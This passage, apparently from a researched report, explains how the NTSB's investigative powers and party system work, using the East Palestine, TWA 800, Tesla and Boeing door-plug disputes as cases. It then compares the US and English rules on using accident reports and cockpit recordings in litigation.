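The main exception is for intentional crime. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, tells the board that the circumstances "reasonably indicate" that someone may have caused the accident by an intentional criminal act, the board must give up its priority to the FBI. The threshold is low because evidence from a bombing needs a chain of custody from the first hour, long before anyone can prove there was a bomb. If a federal law enforcement agency only suspects such an act and tells the board so, the board must still take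 steps to preserve the evidence of it.

The NTSB loses its priority only when the suspected crime is intentional. Careless or even reckless conduct can be criminal, and prosecutors may pursue it, but the NTSB's investigation still takes priority. Otherwise the board could lose priority in many of the accidents from which it has most to learn.

The board may also continue its own investigation after a handover, and how much it does depends on whether anything is left to explain. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, the FBI led the investigation, and the NTSB provided technical help but did not issue a probable cause of its own.

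### East Palestine

The NTSB's chair has given an unusually detailed public account of how Norfolk Southern resisted an investigation. On 3 February 2023, one of the company's freight trains derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing had burned for more than 20 miles. More than three dozen cars left the track, including 11 carrying hazardous materials. Three days later, officials who feared an explosion had five tank cars of vinyl chloride blown open and the chemical burned.

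The investigators wanted to know whether burning the vinyl chloride had been necessary. The answer depended partly on temperature, because the feared chemical reaction would have heated the cars. SPSI, a contractor working for the railroad, told the NTSB that it had not taken or kept written records of temperature trends. Employees' texts and emails later proved that it had, according to Stephens (2024), who covered the board's final meeting in *NTSB chair rips Norfolk Southern's 'unprecedented and reprehensible' response to derailment probe*. ABC News' *NTSB chair says Norfolk Southern interfered with derailment probe* adds that one employee disclosed this in later interviews, and that investigators waited about two months for the messages. The evidence indicated that the cars had been cooling. The board concluded that the decision to burn the chemical was flawed, and that the railroad and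 its contractors had withheld information from the chemical's manufacturer.

A subpoena to the contractor might have achieved little at the start, since a firm that says it has no records can say so again under subpoena. The interviews let the investigators check that answer. Demands for documents work much better when investigators can also question the people who would have written the documents.

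Homendy said that the railroad, Norfolk Southern, had repeatedly delayed or failed to provide information, and that twice, at her staff's request, she telephoned to say she would issue subpoenas unless it arrived immediately. According to Transportation Today News' *Norfolk Southern Blasted by Government*, the information came only under those threats. The threats depended on the board's legal power to issue subpoenas, but if Homendy's account is right, the board did not have to use that power, and it does not seem to have needed a court. The power probably works this way most of the time.

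A court order could not have recovered video that Norfolk Southern had already overwritten. On the day of the derailment, the lead investigator, Ruben Payan, told the railroad to preserve all evidence, and over the next two weeks he asked five times for a full download of the locomotive's recorders. On 16 February Norfolk Southern told the board that only 20 minutes of video remained. Homendy told Global News that the cab camera could hold 12 hours. The railroad had put the locomotive straight back into service, and new footage had overwritten everything except the 15 minutes before the derailment and the five minutes after it.

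Norfolk Southern also commissioned experiments on vinyl chloride and tried four times to add the results to the record. The NTSB's control over testing doesn't obviously cover these experiments, because they used off-the-shelf chemical and not evidence from the site. Payan still refused to admit the results, and the board's general counsel confirmed that the decision was his. The railroad then emailed the five board members, urging them to overrule him.

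Norfolk Southern rejected all of this, saying it had cooperated "fully and ethically" at all times and had only wanted the board to have the relevant information. No court examined the dispute, so most of the story comes from Homendy, although the lost footage and the contractor's messages are harder to explain as a difference of opinion. Allan Rutter, a former head of the federal railway regulator, supported Homendy's defence of her staff but doubted that the meeting on East Palestine was the right place for it. Homendy herself had feared that the quarrel would overshadow the findings. She promised an internal review of whether the NTSB's policies protected it well enough from interference, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported.

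House Oversight Committee Democrats (2023) complained in a letter to the railroad that its lawyers had cited NTSB regulations as a reason not to give the committee documents. That argument is hard to accept, because Section 1131 leaves other federal agencies free to get information directly from the companies involved in an accident, and it would be odd if Congress had left itself with less access. But a company facing several inquiries has an incentive to use one as an excuse for delaying another.

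### Where the powers stop

A subpoena can summon a witness or a document from "any place in the United States", so it does not reach those abroad, such as an engineer at Airbus in Toulouse. The 2024 provision on design data covers parent companies and suppliers, some of which are foreign, but a US court could enforce it only against companies within its jurisdiction. In aviation, investigators usually obtain foreign evidence through governments. Annex 13 obliges other states to provide the relevant information they have when the investigating state asks, and a foreign manufacturer's experts can come as advisers to their country's accredited representative. This works well between states with a strong interest in each other's cooperation, but it is a much weaker guarantee than a court order when relations are bad.

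The military services investigate accidents that involve only military aircraft, and they pass on what they decide would help air safety. When an accident involves both military and civilian aircraft, the NTSB leads and the military takes part. However, the board's powers do not give its investigators a right to read classified records. The agency that holds the records normally decides who may see them, and the NTSB would find it difficult to take another government agency to court over a refusal.

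The last limit is that investigators can't obtain a record that nobody made, and the duty to preserve records doesn't require anyone to make one. In 2024, investigators found that Boeing had no paperwork for the removal of a panel that later blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet. Whether a useful record exists usually depends on whether a regulator had already required it. The FAA requires airliners to carry flight recorders, so the NTSB can normally expect to find them. The Federal Railroad Administration adopted its camera rule eight months after East Palestine and applied it only to passenger trains, so no federal rule had required Norfolk Southern to record the cab video it lost.

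## The party system: manufacturers inside the investigation

The NTSB can compel a manufacturer to hand over drawings and data, but it also needs people who can interpret them. The designers of an aircraft may be the only ones who know why a particular valve behaves as it does, and no agency could employ a specialist in every aircraft, locomotive and ship in service. *Fly By*, investigative journalism from the Arnolt Center, reported that the NTSB had fewer than 100 investigative staff for more than 1,200 aviation events a year.

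The board borrows experts from the organisations involved in the accident, which it calls parties. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties. Many of the people collecting the evidence may therefore work for organisations that the final report will criticise.

### Who gets in, and on what terms

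Under part 831 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the investigator in charge chooses the parties. A party's employees, activities or products must have been involved in the accident, and it must be able to send qualified technical people who can actively help. Where practicable, those people should have had no direct part in the accident. The FAA has a legal right to take part in aviation cases, as the Coast Guard does at sea. For everyone else participation is a privilege, and the NTSB's guidance describes its choice of parties as final and "not appealable".

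Each representative then signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*. The representative accepts that the company must follow the investigators' directions and may not withhold anything relevant. They also certify that they are taking part to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation, and acknowledge that the facts gathered may be used in a lawsuit. Once the investigator in charge lifts the restrictions on sharing information, the company may not claim legal privilege in such a suit over anything it received through the investigation. The board writes these terms, whereas AI companies usually set the terms on which they admit outside researchers.

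Federal agencies don't sign the agreement, although they must follow the same rules. When the board revised Part 831 in 2017, airlines and two pilots' unions objected that agencies needed to be reminded of those rules as much as anyone. The board kept the exemption, explaining in NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017) that its investigators already brief agency staff on their obligations.

A party's representative may not hold a legal position or represent claimants or insurers. NTSB guidance (2024) also bars lawyers and public relations staff from the evening progress meetings at the accident site. But a witness may bring one representative, who may be a lawyer, to an interview, as long as the representative doesn't add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer. Companies also take legal advice before they send anyone. A list of dos and don'ts on JD Supra, a site where law firms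 publish, warns parties not to assign staff without first teaching them how to protect the company within the NTSB's rules.

The 2017 revision requires a party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident to tell the investigator in charge and hand over the findings. Boeing, GE and Textron feared that they would need permission before starting such a review and that this would delay safety improvements, but the final rule requires only notice and the results. A company may mark passages as legally privileged, and the board then decides whether they are relevant and whether it needs to publish them. Families of those killed on Continental Flight 3407 in 2009 supported the change because they wanted companies to be completely open with investigators.

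### Work in the groups

The investigator in charge assigns the parties' employees to technical groups, and each party joins only the groups where its knowledge is useful. Members must report whatever they learn to the group's chair before they may tell their own company's coordinator at the site. If employees obey this rule, it stops their company from discussing an awkward discovery internally before the board knows about it.

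Before they leave the site, the group's members review and sign a common set of field notes. A member who disagrees with part of the notes signs anyway and writes the objection beside the disputed passage. The chair doesn't need the members' agreement to the factual report that follows, but members who think it is wrong or incomplete can say so at a technical review meeting.

This procedure offers some protection against bias, because the parties in a group often have conflicting interests. If a part failed, its manufacturer may prefer to blame maintenance while the airline prefers to blame the design, and the pilots' union will resist blaming the crew. An engineer who wanted to leave out an inconvenient measurement would have to do it in front of people with a reason to object. The protection is weaker when the other parties lack the knowledge to notice an omission, or when they all benefit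 from it.

Section 831.13 requires parties to promptly give the board any information they obtain and limits who else may see it. Inside the company, they may share it with people who need it to address a safety problem, but they must tell the investigator in charge about a planned improvement before making it. Almost any other release needs the investigator's approval. The guidance attached to the party agreement also bars parties from commenting publicly on possible findings until the board adopts its final report. The board argues that early releases may be wrong or incomplete and that the public will trust an investigation more if it "speaks with one voice".

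Near the end of an investigation, a party may propose findings, including a probable cause and safety recommendations. After that it has no formal say, and the NTSB does not let it address the members at the public meeting. Parties can still try to influence the members earlier. The advice on JD Supra includes meeting them before the public meeting, and the Congressional Research Service (2006) described concern about companies lobbying NTSB officials over the scope or wording of findings. Outsiders can see what a company wanted by reading its written submission, but they have no such access to a private conversation.

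### The fuel tank study Boeing did not find

The main objection to the party system is that "the people with the biggest potential financial liabilities", as Salon (1999) described the parties, help establish why the accident happened. They can influence the investigation without lying, because the expert who knows the product best also has the most say in which tests seem worth doing.

*INTEGRITY IN GOVERNMENT?* (2016), a post on an air crash litigation blog, called manufacturers foxes guarding the henhouse and claimed that this was why the NTSB virtually always blamed pilots. Lawyers who sue manufacturers have an interest in that claim, and several of the board's best-known reports contradict it. In the Washington collision, the board listed the FAA's failures first, even though the FAA takes part in every aviation case. But such reports cannot show that parties never weaken a finding,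 because evidence that a party keeps out of an investigation does not appear in the report.

Evidence missing from an investigation sometimes turns up later. On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, broke up off Long Island soon after leaving New York, killing all 230 people aboard. Investigators wanted to know how hot the fuel tank in the centre of the wing could get. Boeing had assigned experts from its commercial aircraft division to work with the NTSB full-time, and the NTSB asked the company to search its records for anything on heating problems in these tanks. The division answered that it had no data from tests of heat build-up in a 747's centre tank. According to the NTSB, Boeing officials also said at first that the tank could not get hotter than a certain temperature, and backed away from this claim only after both sides had run tests.

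Boeing's military division had studied the problem in 1980, after centre tanks overheated on the E-4B, the Air Force's version of the 747. It advised the Air Force to take precautions such as flying with that tank empty. GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999), a letter from Congress's audit agency to Senator Charles Grassley, describes what happened to the study. In December 1997, 17 months after the crash, a librarian found it while clearing out a Boeing facility in Oklahoma. The military division decided the study belonged to the Air Force and sent it there. Both the NTSB and Boeing's commercial division said they first heard of it in March 1999, at an Air Force meeting. The NTSB asked for the whole study but received only a summary. The Air Force handed over the full text in June 1999, after Grassley's subcommittee intervened.

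Officials in Boeing's commercial division admitted to GAO that they should have found the study in 1996, and blamed human error for missing it. Boeing (1999) then put out a release headed "GAO Finds Boeing Did Not Withhold Fuel Tank Report", which quoted Grassley as saying that GAO had found no evidence of a conspiracy. The headline overstated GAO's letter. GAO recorded that Boeing's officials knew of nobody who had withheld the study on purpose, but it made no finding of its own about intent. CBS News' *Flight 800 Paper Trail* quoted Joe Lynchner, a relative of victims, as saying that "angry and indignant" was a great understatement of how he felt.

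Boeing's chairman, Phil Condit, said that the study concerned a different configuration and would not have changed the outcome of the investigation. He was probably right about the outcome. The NTSB issued recommendations on heat in these tanks in December 1996 without the study, and in August 2000 it named the 747's design as a contributing factor, because it placed heat sources under the tank with no means of limiting the heat or making the vapour nonflammable. The board's leaders told GAO that the study would have saved them work after the TWA crash, and that they might have issued their recommendations sooner if they had had it in 1990, when the centre tank of a Boeing 737 exploded in Manila.

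A poor search explains Boeing's 1996 answer at least as well as concealment does. What happened in December 1997 is harder to excuse, because the NTSB's interest in hot fuel tanks had been public for a year by then and Boeing had the document in hand. Lending engineers to the investigation didn't help, because they came from one division and the study came from another. A subpoena might not have helped in 1996 either, because the same people would have searched the same records.

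### What RAND advised

Jim Hall, then chair of the NTSB, commissioned the think tank RAND to examine how the agency investigated accidents. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) focused on airline accidents and combined quantitative data on the agency's operations with qualitative research. RAND called it the most comprehensive examination of the NTSB in the agency's 30-year history.

Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system works well in most circumstances but has "inherent conflicts of interest" that could damage an investigation's integrity, or appear to. They recommended strengthening the system, not abolishing it, because the NTSB could not get the same knowledge of a design anywhere else. They were at least as worried about the NTSB itself, which they thought lacked training, equipment and laboratories and had poor control of its information. These weaknesses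 make the conflicts of interest worse, because investigators who cannot check a manufacturer's answer have to rely on it.

The researchers also urged the board to make more use of independent specialists, such as those in government laboratories and universities. The board does not seem to have done this enough to resolve the concern. In June 2006 the Congressional Research Service still listed the NTSB's heavy reliance on experts with a vested interest as a prominent issue, and described calls for closer ties with laboratories and universities. Under the guidance for parties, outside consultants can still join the groups only "in extremely rare circumstances", because parties are there to contribute knowledge of their own products. This doesn't prevent the board from commissioning a laboratory itself. In 2024 Congress gave the board the power to demand design data for its own simulations,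 which addresses the same weakness by helping its staff check what manufacturers tell them.

### Tesla in 2018

The board enforces its rules mainly by threatening to remove a party from the investigation. On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang died when his Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. Tesla became a party. On 27 March it said it would share no further details until the investigation ended, but three days later it published data from the car. According to Tesla, the car had warned Huang earlier in the drive to hold the wheel and had not detected his hands on it for six seconds before the crash. *Behind Tesla's War of Words With the Federal Agency* (Korosec, 2018) reconstructs the dispute between Tesla and the board day by day.

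Robert Sumwalt, then the board's chairman, spoke to Elon Musk by telephone on 6 April. According to a letter from the NTSB (2018), Sumwalt explained the rules and warned that the board typically removes parties that break them, and Musk replied that Tesla wanted to stay. A few days later, after Huang's family had hired a law firm, Tesla issued a statement blaming Huang for the crash. Sumwalt told Musk on 11 April that Tesla was no longer a party. Tesla insisted it had withdrawn the day before.

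Tesla complained that the NTSB had told it to make no more statements during the investigation, which would take one to two years, while the NTSB itself released "partial bits of incomplete information". Tesla said it had to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. The complaint has some merit, because two years is a long time for a company to stay silent while newspapers speculate about whether its product kills people, and the board's own briefings can feed the speculation. But Tesla used its freedom to speak to blame a dead man, whose family had no place in the investigation and could not check the evidence there.

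After its removal, Tesla could no longer follow the investigation from the inside, but the NTSB needed the company's data and still expected answers to its requests. The NTSB also kept Tesla as a party to two other investigations, into a crash near Culver City and a battery fire near Lake Forest. In a statement reprinted in Turpen's *NTSB Gives Tesla Its Walking Papers*, Sumwalt added that nothing in the agreement stops a company from acting quickly against a danger to the public.

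The board rarely removes a party from an investigation. In 2009 it removed the air traffic controllers' union from the investigation of a mid-air collision in New York, according to Automotive Fleet. In 2014 it removed the parcel carrier UPS and a pilots' union after each commented publicly on the crash of a UPS cargo plane, according to KQED.

### Boeing and the door plug

In 2024 the board tried penalizing a party without removing it from the investigation. On 5 January a panel covering an unused emergency exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. Boeing signed the party agreement two days later, and in March the NTSB first warned it to protect investigative information.

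On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president for quality, briefed journalists on the company's improvements. Two days later the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that Lund had released non-public information and speculated about causes, and that some of what she said was either inaccurate or new to the NTSB. If Lund gave reporters relevant facts that investigators had never received, Boeing had broken its duty to share information with investigators as well as its duty not to release it publicly. The NTSB also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the panel.

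The NTSB considered removing Boeing as a party but instead kept it on without access to the information investigators were producing, so Boeing still had a party's duties but lost the main benefit. The board also said it would subpoena Boeing to appear at a hearing in August, where the company, unlike the parties to the hearing, could not question other participants. In *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the board said it would give details to the Justice Department's fraud division, which may have worried Boeing more than anything the board could do itself, because the division was already investigating the company over an earlier agreement to defer prosecution.

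The board's own penalties are small. In the 2022 edition of Part 831, the maximum civil fine is $1,850. It applies to breaches of a few listed sections of the statute, not to breaches of the party agreement. The board also loses useful help when it expels a manufacturer, so the threat of expulsion is most credible against a party it can do without.

Companies nevertheless think removal is serious enough to deserve a fair hearing. During the 2017 revision, United Airlines asked that a third party, such as a federal judge, hear the case before the board removed anyone. The board refused, reasoning that a company is entitled to a hearing only if it stands to lose a significant property interest, and that party status is not one. It added that it rarely needs to remove a party and does so only as a last resort. The refusal keeps investigations moving, but it leaves the board to judge complaints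 about its own conduct, such as Tesla's.

Boeing's roles as helper and offender in the case do not seem to have softened the outcome. In June 2025 the board concluded that inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing had led to the blowout, and also criticised the FAA, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

In most of these disputes, the board punished parties for speaking publicly. Failing to give the board information is probably a greater danger to an investigation, but it is much harder to detect. The NTSB could read Tesla's statement the day after the company issued it, but it learned of the 1980 fuel tank study almost three years after it first asked Boeing for such material.

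### Families and their experts

The National Air Disaster Alliance, which represents victims' families, asked for a place in investigations during the 2017 revision. It argued that industry representatives with "a strong economic interest in the outcomes" dominated the party process. The Alliance said that family organisations with long experience of air safety should count as technical experts, and that their presence would counter the appearance of a conflict of interest. It also wanted the NTSB to publish the names of all participants, whom they represented and who attended each group's meetings.

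The board replied that family organisations lack the technical expertise its investigations require, and that a separate division keeps families informed. It also denied any conflict of interest. It argued that investigations are factual, not adversarial, and have no legal consequences, and that the board alone analyses the evidence and decides the cause.

Its first point is reasonable but limited. The board admits parties for what they know about the aircraft or the operation, and losing a relative does not provide that knowledge. If it admitted people because they had a stake in the result, it would also struggle to exclude insurers and lawyers. But the rules would exclude even a qualified metallurgist nominated by the families if that person represented claimants or had no product or employee involved in the accident.

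The denial of any conflict is much less convincing. In a study that the board's own chairman commissioned, RAND had called the conflicts inherent. Because the facts may turn up in litigation, the party agreement requires representatives to promise that they are not there to prepare for it. Although the board analyses the evidence alone, the parties help to gather it.

Access to evidence is also unequal. According to Daily Journal's account of aircraft litigation, people suing over a crash generally can't get the wreckage, maintenance records or recorder data until the investigation ends, though some information may come out earlier. Meanwhile, the manufacturer's engineers have handled the parts and discussed them with investigators. The agreement forbids them to take part for the purpose of litigation, but they can't forget what they have seen. The kind of independent expert RAND had in mind,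 with no client on either side, would not remove this advantage, but would give families someone inside the investigation with no obligation to the manufacturer.

### Accredited representatives and the draft report

Most other countries, including Britain, follow Annex 13 more closely and have no equivalent of the American party system. A foreign manufacturer takes part through its government's accredited representative. If a Boeing crashes in Britain, the company's engineers may come as technical advisers to the NTSB's representative, working under NTSB supervision and bound by its limits on releasing information. In an NTSB investigation in the United States, the same engineers would answer directly to the investigator in charge. The NTSB proposed in 2014 to rename its parties "technical advisors", but dropped the idea in 2017, partly because the new name would have blurred this difference.

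The international arrangement places a second public agency between the investigators and a foreign company. The NTSB knows Boeing well and can tell the AAIB when Boeing's answers seem incomplete. It could also be tempted to defend an important national manufacturer, although its record with Boeing gives little sign of that. When the manufacturer is in the investigating country, there is no second agency, and the investigators have to manage the same conflict of interest as the NTSB.

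The two systems also differ at the end of an investigation. Under Annex 13, the investigating state sends a draft of the final report to the other participating states, which often ask their technical advisers for comments. If a state replies within 60 days, the investigating state must either amend the draft to reflect the comments or, if the other state wishes, attach them to the report. The European regulation that Britain kept also has the AAIB seek comments from the designer, manufacturer and operator through the authorities concerned. The companies can therefore respond to the draft analysis before the report is published.

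American parties normally write their submissions without seeing the board's analysis. Before the board proposed its new rules in 2014, the trade group Airlines for America asked it to share draft reports, including the analytical conclusions, as Annex 13 provides. The board declined to write this into its regulations in the final rule of 2017, saying that it might not work for every kind of transport, but it kept the option of sharing a draft when that would help an investigation.

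Showing companies a draft can catch technical mistakes before publication, and avoidable errors expose a board to criticism. But it also lets a manufacturer bargain privately over wording. If the final text changes, readers may not learn who asked for the change or why, unless the comments are published with the report. The American submission is less useful for correcting the board's reasoning, but anyone can read it in the docket and compare what the manufacturer wanted with what the board decided.

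## Legal limits on using findings to assign blame

An American jury deciding a claim for damages over an accident may never learn what the NTSB concluded about it, even though the board's report is public. The usual explanation is that safety investigations are not about blame, a phrase that covers three separate rules. A country can have one of these rules without the others.

Three kinds of rule limit the use of a safety board's findings to assign blame. The first limits the board to finding causes and keeps it from deciding who is at fault. The second, an evidentiary bar, keeps all or part of the board's report out of court. The third protects the material behind the report, such as cockpit recordings and what witnesses told investigators. The United States and Britain both have the first kind of rule, following Annex 13. The United States also bars the board's report from damages suits,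 but England doesn't. England strongly protects statements to investigators, while the American statute mainly protects recordings.

Even a board that stays within its role can produce useful evidence for a lawsuit. A finding that poor training caused a crash isn't a finding of negligence, but a judge or jury deciding that question would want to read it. Lawmakers therefore have to decide separately whether courts may see the report.

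### What the American bar covers

Under section 1154(b) of Title 49 (Transportation) of the U.S. Code, no part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report may be "admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over anything the report discusses. Congress included the same rule in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, nine years before it created the NTSB.

Because of the word "used", the bar covers more than showing the report to a jury. In a dispute between Olympic Air and a helicopter parts company, a federal court in Washington State struck out a board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. An expert who agrees with the board has to base that conclusion on other material.

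On its face, the bar covers only a "civil action for damages", not a criminal prosecution, an FAA case against a pilot's licence or a hearing in Congress. A prosecutor could therefore try to use a board report against a company, but would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on hearsay and opinion evidence.

The bar also applies to both sides. If a pilot's widow sues the manufacturer, neither of them can show the jury a report, whether it criticises the manufacturer or blames the pilot's flying.

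### Why the investigators' facts are usable

For years American courts disagreed about how much of the NTSB's work the bar covered. In *Keen*, a federal appeals court let investigators testify about facts they had observed, reasoning that Congress had meant to exclude only opinions better left to a jury. A trial court later extended this reasoning to the board's accident report and admitted everything except the conclusions on probable cause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois called that extension flawed in *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991).

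In *Chiron v. NTSB* (1999), which Alan Armstrong Law quotes, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed with three other appeals courts that the plain words of the statute make the whole board report inadmissible in civil litigation. The court also explained how the confusion over facts arose. When courts read the bar as covering investigators' reports too, they had a reason to make an exception for facts. Once they read it more narrowly, the exception was unnecessary because the investigators' reports were available.

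The NTSB's regulations, in part 835 of title 49, make the same distinction. *Definitions* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012) describes a "Board accident report" as the report containing the board's determinations, including probable cause. A "factual accident report" contains the results of the investigator's work, and there is "no statutory bar" to using it in litigation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). In a major investigation, factual accident reports include the group chairs' factual reports. Families suing over the Washington collision could therefore use those reports, but not the board's findings.

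Whether a statement can be used in court depends on which document it appears in, not on what kind of statement it is. An altitude reading can be used from a group chair's report but not from the board's final report. This rule saves judges from going through a long report line by line to separate facts from conclusions, as the *Keen* approach came to require.

NTSB employees may testify about what they found, but not give opinions on the cause. They may refresh their memory from their own factual report and cite it, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of reports* (1990) they may not use the board's accident report "for any purpose" while testifying. They may not testify about everything in the factual report either, because it is written partly to inform the public and may contain conclusions. The NTSB's general counsel must approve any testimony in advance, and employees must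 forward any subpoena to the general counsel, who decides how to respond.

In criminal cases too, the NTSB prefers its staff to give depositions (sworn testimony outside the courtroom) after the factual report is out. The Code of Federal Regulations (2009) states that this may be impossible for inquests and grand juries.

The purposes listed in part 835 are to save staff time and public money, keep the board out of unrelated controversies, preserve its impartiality and prevent litigants from extracting its employees' opinions. The list doesn't include protecting witnesses' willingness to talk. These are good reasons for limiting testimony, and preserving impartiality is also a reason to bar the use of reports in lawsuits. Manufacturers already lobby over findings and submit their own proposals. If the board's conclusion could decide a claim worth hundreds of millions of dollars, manufacturers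 would have much more reason to fight over its wording, and the party system would be harder to defend.

### Cockpit recordings

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure, availability, and use of information* bars the board from publishing a cockpit voice or video recording, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. The board must do this at the public hearing if it holds one, or otherwise when most of the other factual reports go into the docket. The public could therefore read what the helicopter pilots said to each other about their height before the Washington collision without hearing the recording.

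Section 1154(a) sets out what a litigant can get beyond the published transcript. It applies to any "judicial proceeding", so unlike the bar on reports it also covers criminal cases. Litigants may not use discovery, the process for demanding evidence, to get the recording, unpublished parts of the transcript or unpublished still images. A judge may make an exception if, after examining the material privately, the judge finds that what is already available isn't enough for a fair trial and that the extra material is necessary for one. If the recording is available, the judge must consider releasing it instead of an unpublished transcript.

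Even then, the judge must issue an order that keeps the material within the case and limits who may see or hear it, and may admit it in evidence only under seal. Congress added the protection for cockpit recordings in 1982 and extended it to recorders in surface vehicles in 2000 and to still images in 2018.

This protection has an exception for evidence that a fair trial depends on, but the bar on using board reports does not. The difference is defensible because a recording may be the only evidence of what a dead pilot said, while another expert can usually redo the board's analysis.

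### The balancing test in Annex 13

Annex 13 protects a longer list of records than the American statute. Paragraph 5.12 of the 2010 edition, as quoted in the High Court's *Sussex Police v Secretary of State for Transport & Anor* (2016), covers all statements that investigators take, communications between the people operating the aircraft, and private medical information. It also covers cockpit recordings, air traffic control recordings, and opinions expressed in the analysis. The investigating state may not release these for purposes other than investigation unless its judicial authority decides that disclosure outweighs the "adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or any future one.

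According to a note to the paragraph, people may stop giving information to investigators if what they volunteered appears in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings. Under the test, a judge must therefore compare the value of evidence in one case with a possible loss of information in every later case. Judges can assess the value of the evidence by examining each document, but they have to predict the loss of information, and they have differed widely on how much proof that prediction needs.

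European Regulation 996/2010, which Britain kept, contains a similar test and adds that a court may release only the data strictly necessary. The UK Government's *Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* make it an offence to knowingly break this protection. The offence applies to inspectors, officials and anyone they have given records to, but it doesn't cover information in a published final report. By 2018, the English courts had already decided that litigants could use the published reports.

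### Rogers v Hoyle

On 15 May 2011 a Tiger Moth biplane crashed in Dorset and killed its passenger, Orlando Rogers. His mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle. They argued that he had tried a loop without enough training and at about 1,400 feet, which was too low to recover from a spin. Hoyle said the rudder pedals had jammed.

The AAIB's report supported the family's case. It included an account from an eyewitness about 350 metres away, who saw the aircraft reach the top of a loop and then spin. The inspectors thought the engine and structure had been in working order. The report also recorded that when they asked Hoyle how to recover from a spin, he left out several crucial steps. His lawyers asked the High Court to exclude the whole report.

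Under a 1943 decision, *Hollington v Hewthorn*, one court's findings aren't evidence in another court. In *Rogers & Anor v Hoyle* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt of the High Court explained that a fair trial requires this rule. A judge has to weigh the evidence personally and shouldn't defer to another judge, who had no special expertise and saw only what the parties chose to present. Accident inspectors are different because they examine the wreckage themselves and know about engineering and earlier accidents. Their opinions carry weight to the extent that they draw on this expertise. If an inspector merely chose between two eyewitnesses' accounts, the judge could do that equally well and should give the inspector's choice no extra weight.

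The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 13 March 2014. Sheehan (2014), who represented the transport secretary in the appeal, summarised the court's reasoning in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence*. The court held that the report's factual statements were admissible as hearsay and its technical opinions as expert evidence. The trial judge should read the whole report and disregard any inadmissible parts. A court could still exclude a report for good reason, but the judges saw none here. According to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision* (2014), the Department for Transport and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, had argued that admitting the report would harm future investigations.

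Even after the ruling, the report's findings didn't bind the court, as the family's lawyers had accepted from the start. Hoyle could still call his own experts.

Juries probably explain much of the difference from American law. Leggatt observed that English judges developed rules excluding relevant evidence when juries still decided civil cases, because they feared jurors would give some evidence too much weight. Judges now decide nearly all civil cases in England, while an American claim for damages over a crash can still go to a jury. Jurors who hear that a federal agency has determined the probable cause may struggle to treat that finding as one opinion among several.

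### The rulings of 2016

Two years later, English judges treated the records behind a report very differently. On 22 August 2015, a Hawker Hunter jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in Sussex, killing 11 people. The pilot, Andrew Hill, survived. Sussex Police, who were investigating possible crimes, asked the High Court for several of the AAIB's records.

Mr Justice Singh refused to release Hill's statements to the inspectors and wrote that it was "almost inconceivable" that such statements could properly be disclosed. He expected a "serious and obvious" chilling effect on future witnesses. He also thought disclosure would be unfair, because AAIB inspectors can compel answers and it is unclear whether they must give the warning that police give suspects. The police could interview Hill themselves and had done so.

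Singh did order the AAIB to give the police film from two cameras in the cockpit, under strict conditions. Hill's aircraft had no flight recorder, so the film was valuable evidence of the flight. No law had required the cameras, and somebody had apparently meant to use the film in a broadcast. Singh doubted that releasing this film would deter pilots from fitting cameras for their own purposes. He refused to release the reports of test flights and of the aircraft's mechanical state, for reasons he set out in a confidential annex.

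The other 2016 case began with a helicopter crash that killed four men in Norfolk in March 2014. The coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, ordered the AAIB to hand over the cockpit recording or a transcript, and twice fined its chief inspector £100 for not complying. The judges quashed the orders and the fines because only the High Court could order disclosure. The UK Inquest Law Blog's *There is no public interest in having unnecessary duplication* argues that the ruling matters beyond this case, because Lord Thomas, the Lord Chief Justice, also advised coroners not to reinvestigate a crash unless they had credible evidence that the AAIB's work was "incomplete, flawed or deficient". He said they should normally treat its findings as the evidence of the cause.

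An English inquest jury generally has to accept a safety board's accident report, which an American jury in a damages case is not allowed to see. At the 2025 inquest into the helicopter crash at Leicester City's football ground, inspectors from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) explained that a bearing in the tail rotor had seized. The jury adopted the AAIB's account, according to 1 Crown Office Row's *Conclusion of inquest into Leicester City helicopter crash* (2025). Requiring a jury to accept the report is less drastic at an inquest than it would be at a trial, because an inquest may not decide civil or criminal liability.

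Still, the rule can be hard on those a report criticises. After two fire service boats collided and killed a young firefighter, Joshua Gardener, the marine investigation branch, the AAIB's equivalent at sea, criticised the service's planning and training. The service wanted to challenge those criticisms, but in *Mid and West Wales Fire & Rescue Service* (2023) Mr Justice Eyre, in the High Court, refused to allow it. He reasoned that the service had been able to comment on a draft of the report, and that fairness did not require a second hearing before a less expert body. Gardener's mother had told the court how the delay was affecting the family, who were still waiting for an inquest after nearly four years.

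The exception for flawed investigations is also hard to use. In a 2022 case, a coroner asked for protected AAIB material to check whether the AAIB's investigation was deficient. The court ruled that she first needed credible evidence of a deficiency. This requirement prevents duplicated work, but it makes mistakes that are evident only in the protected records very hard to find.

### One crash file in two countries

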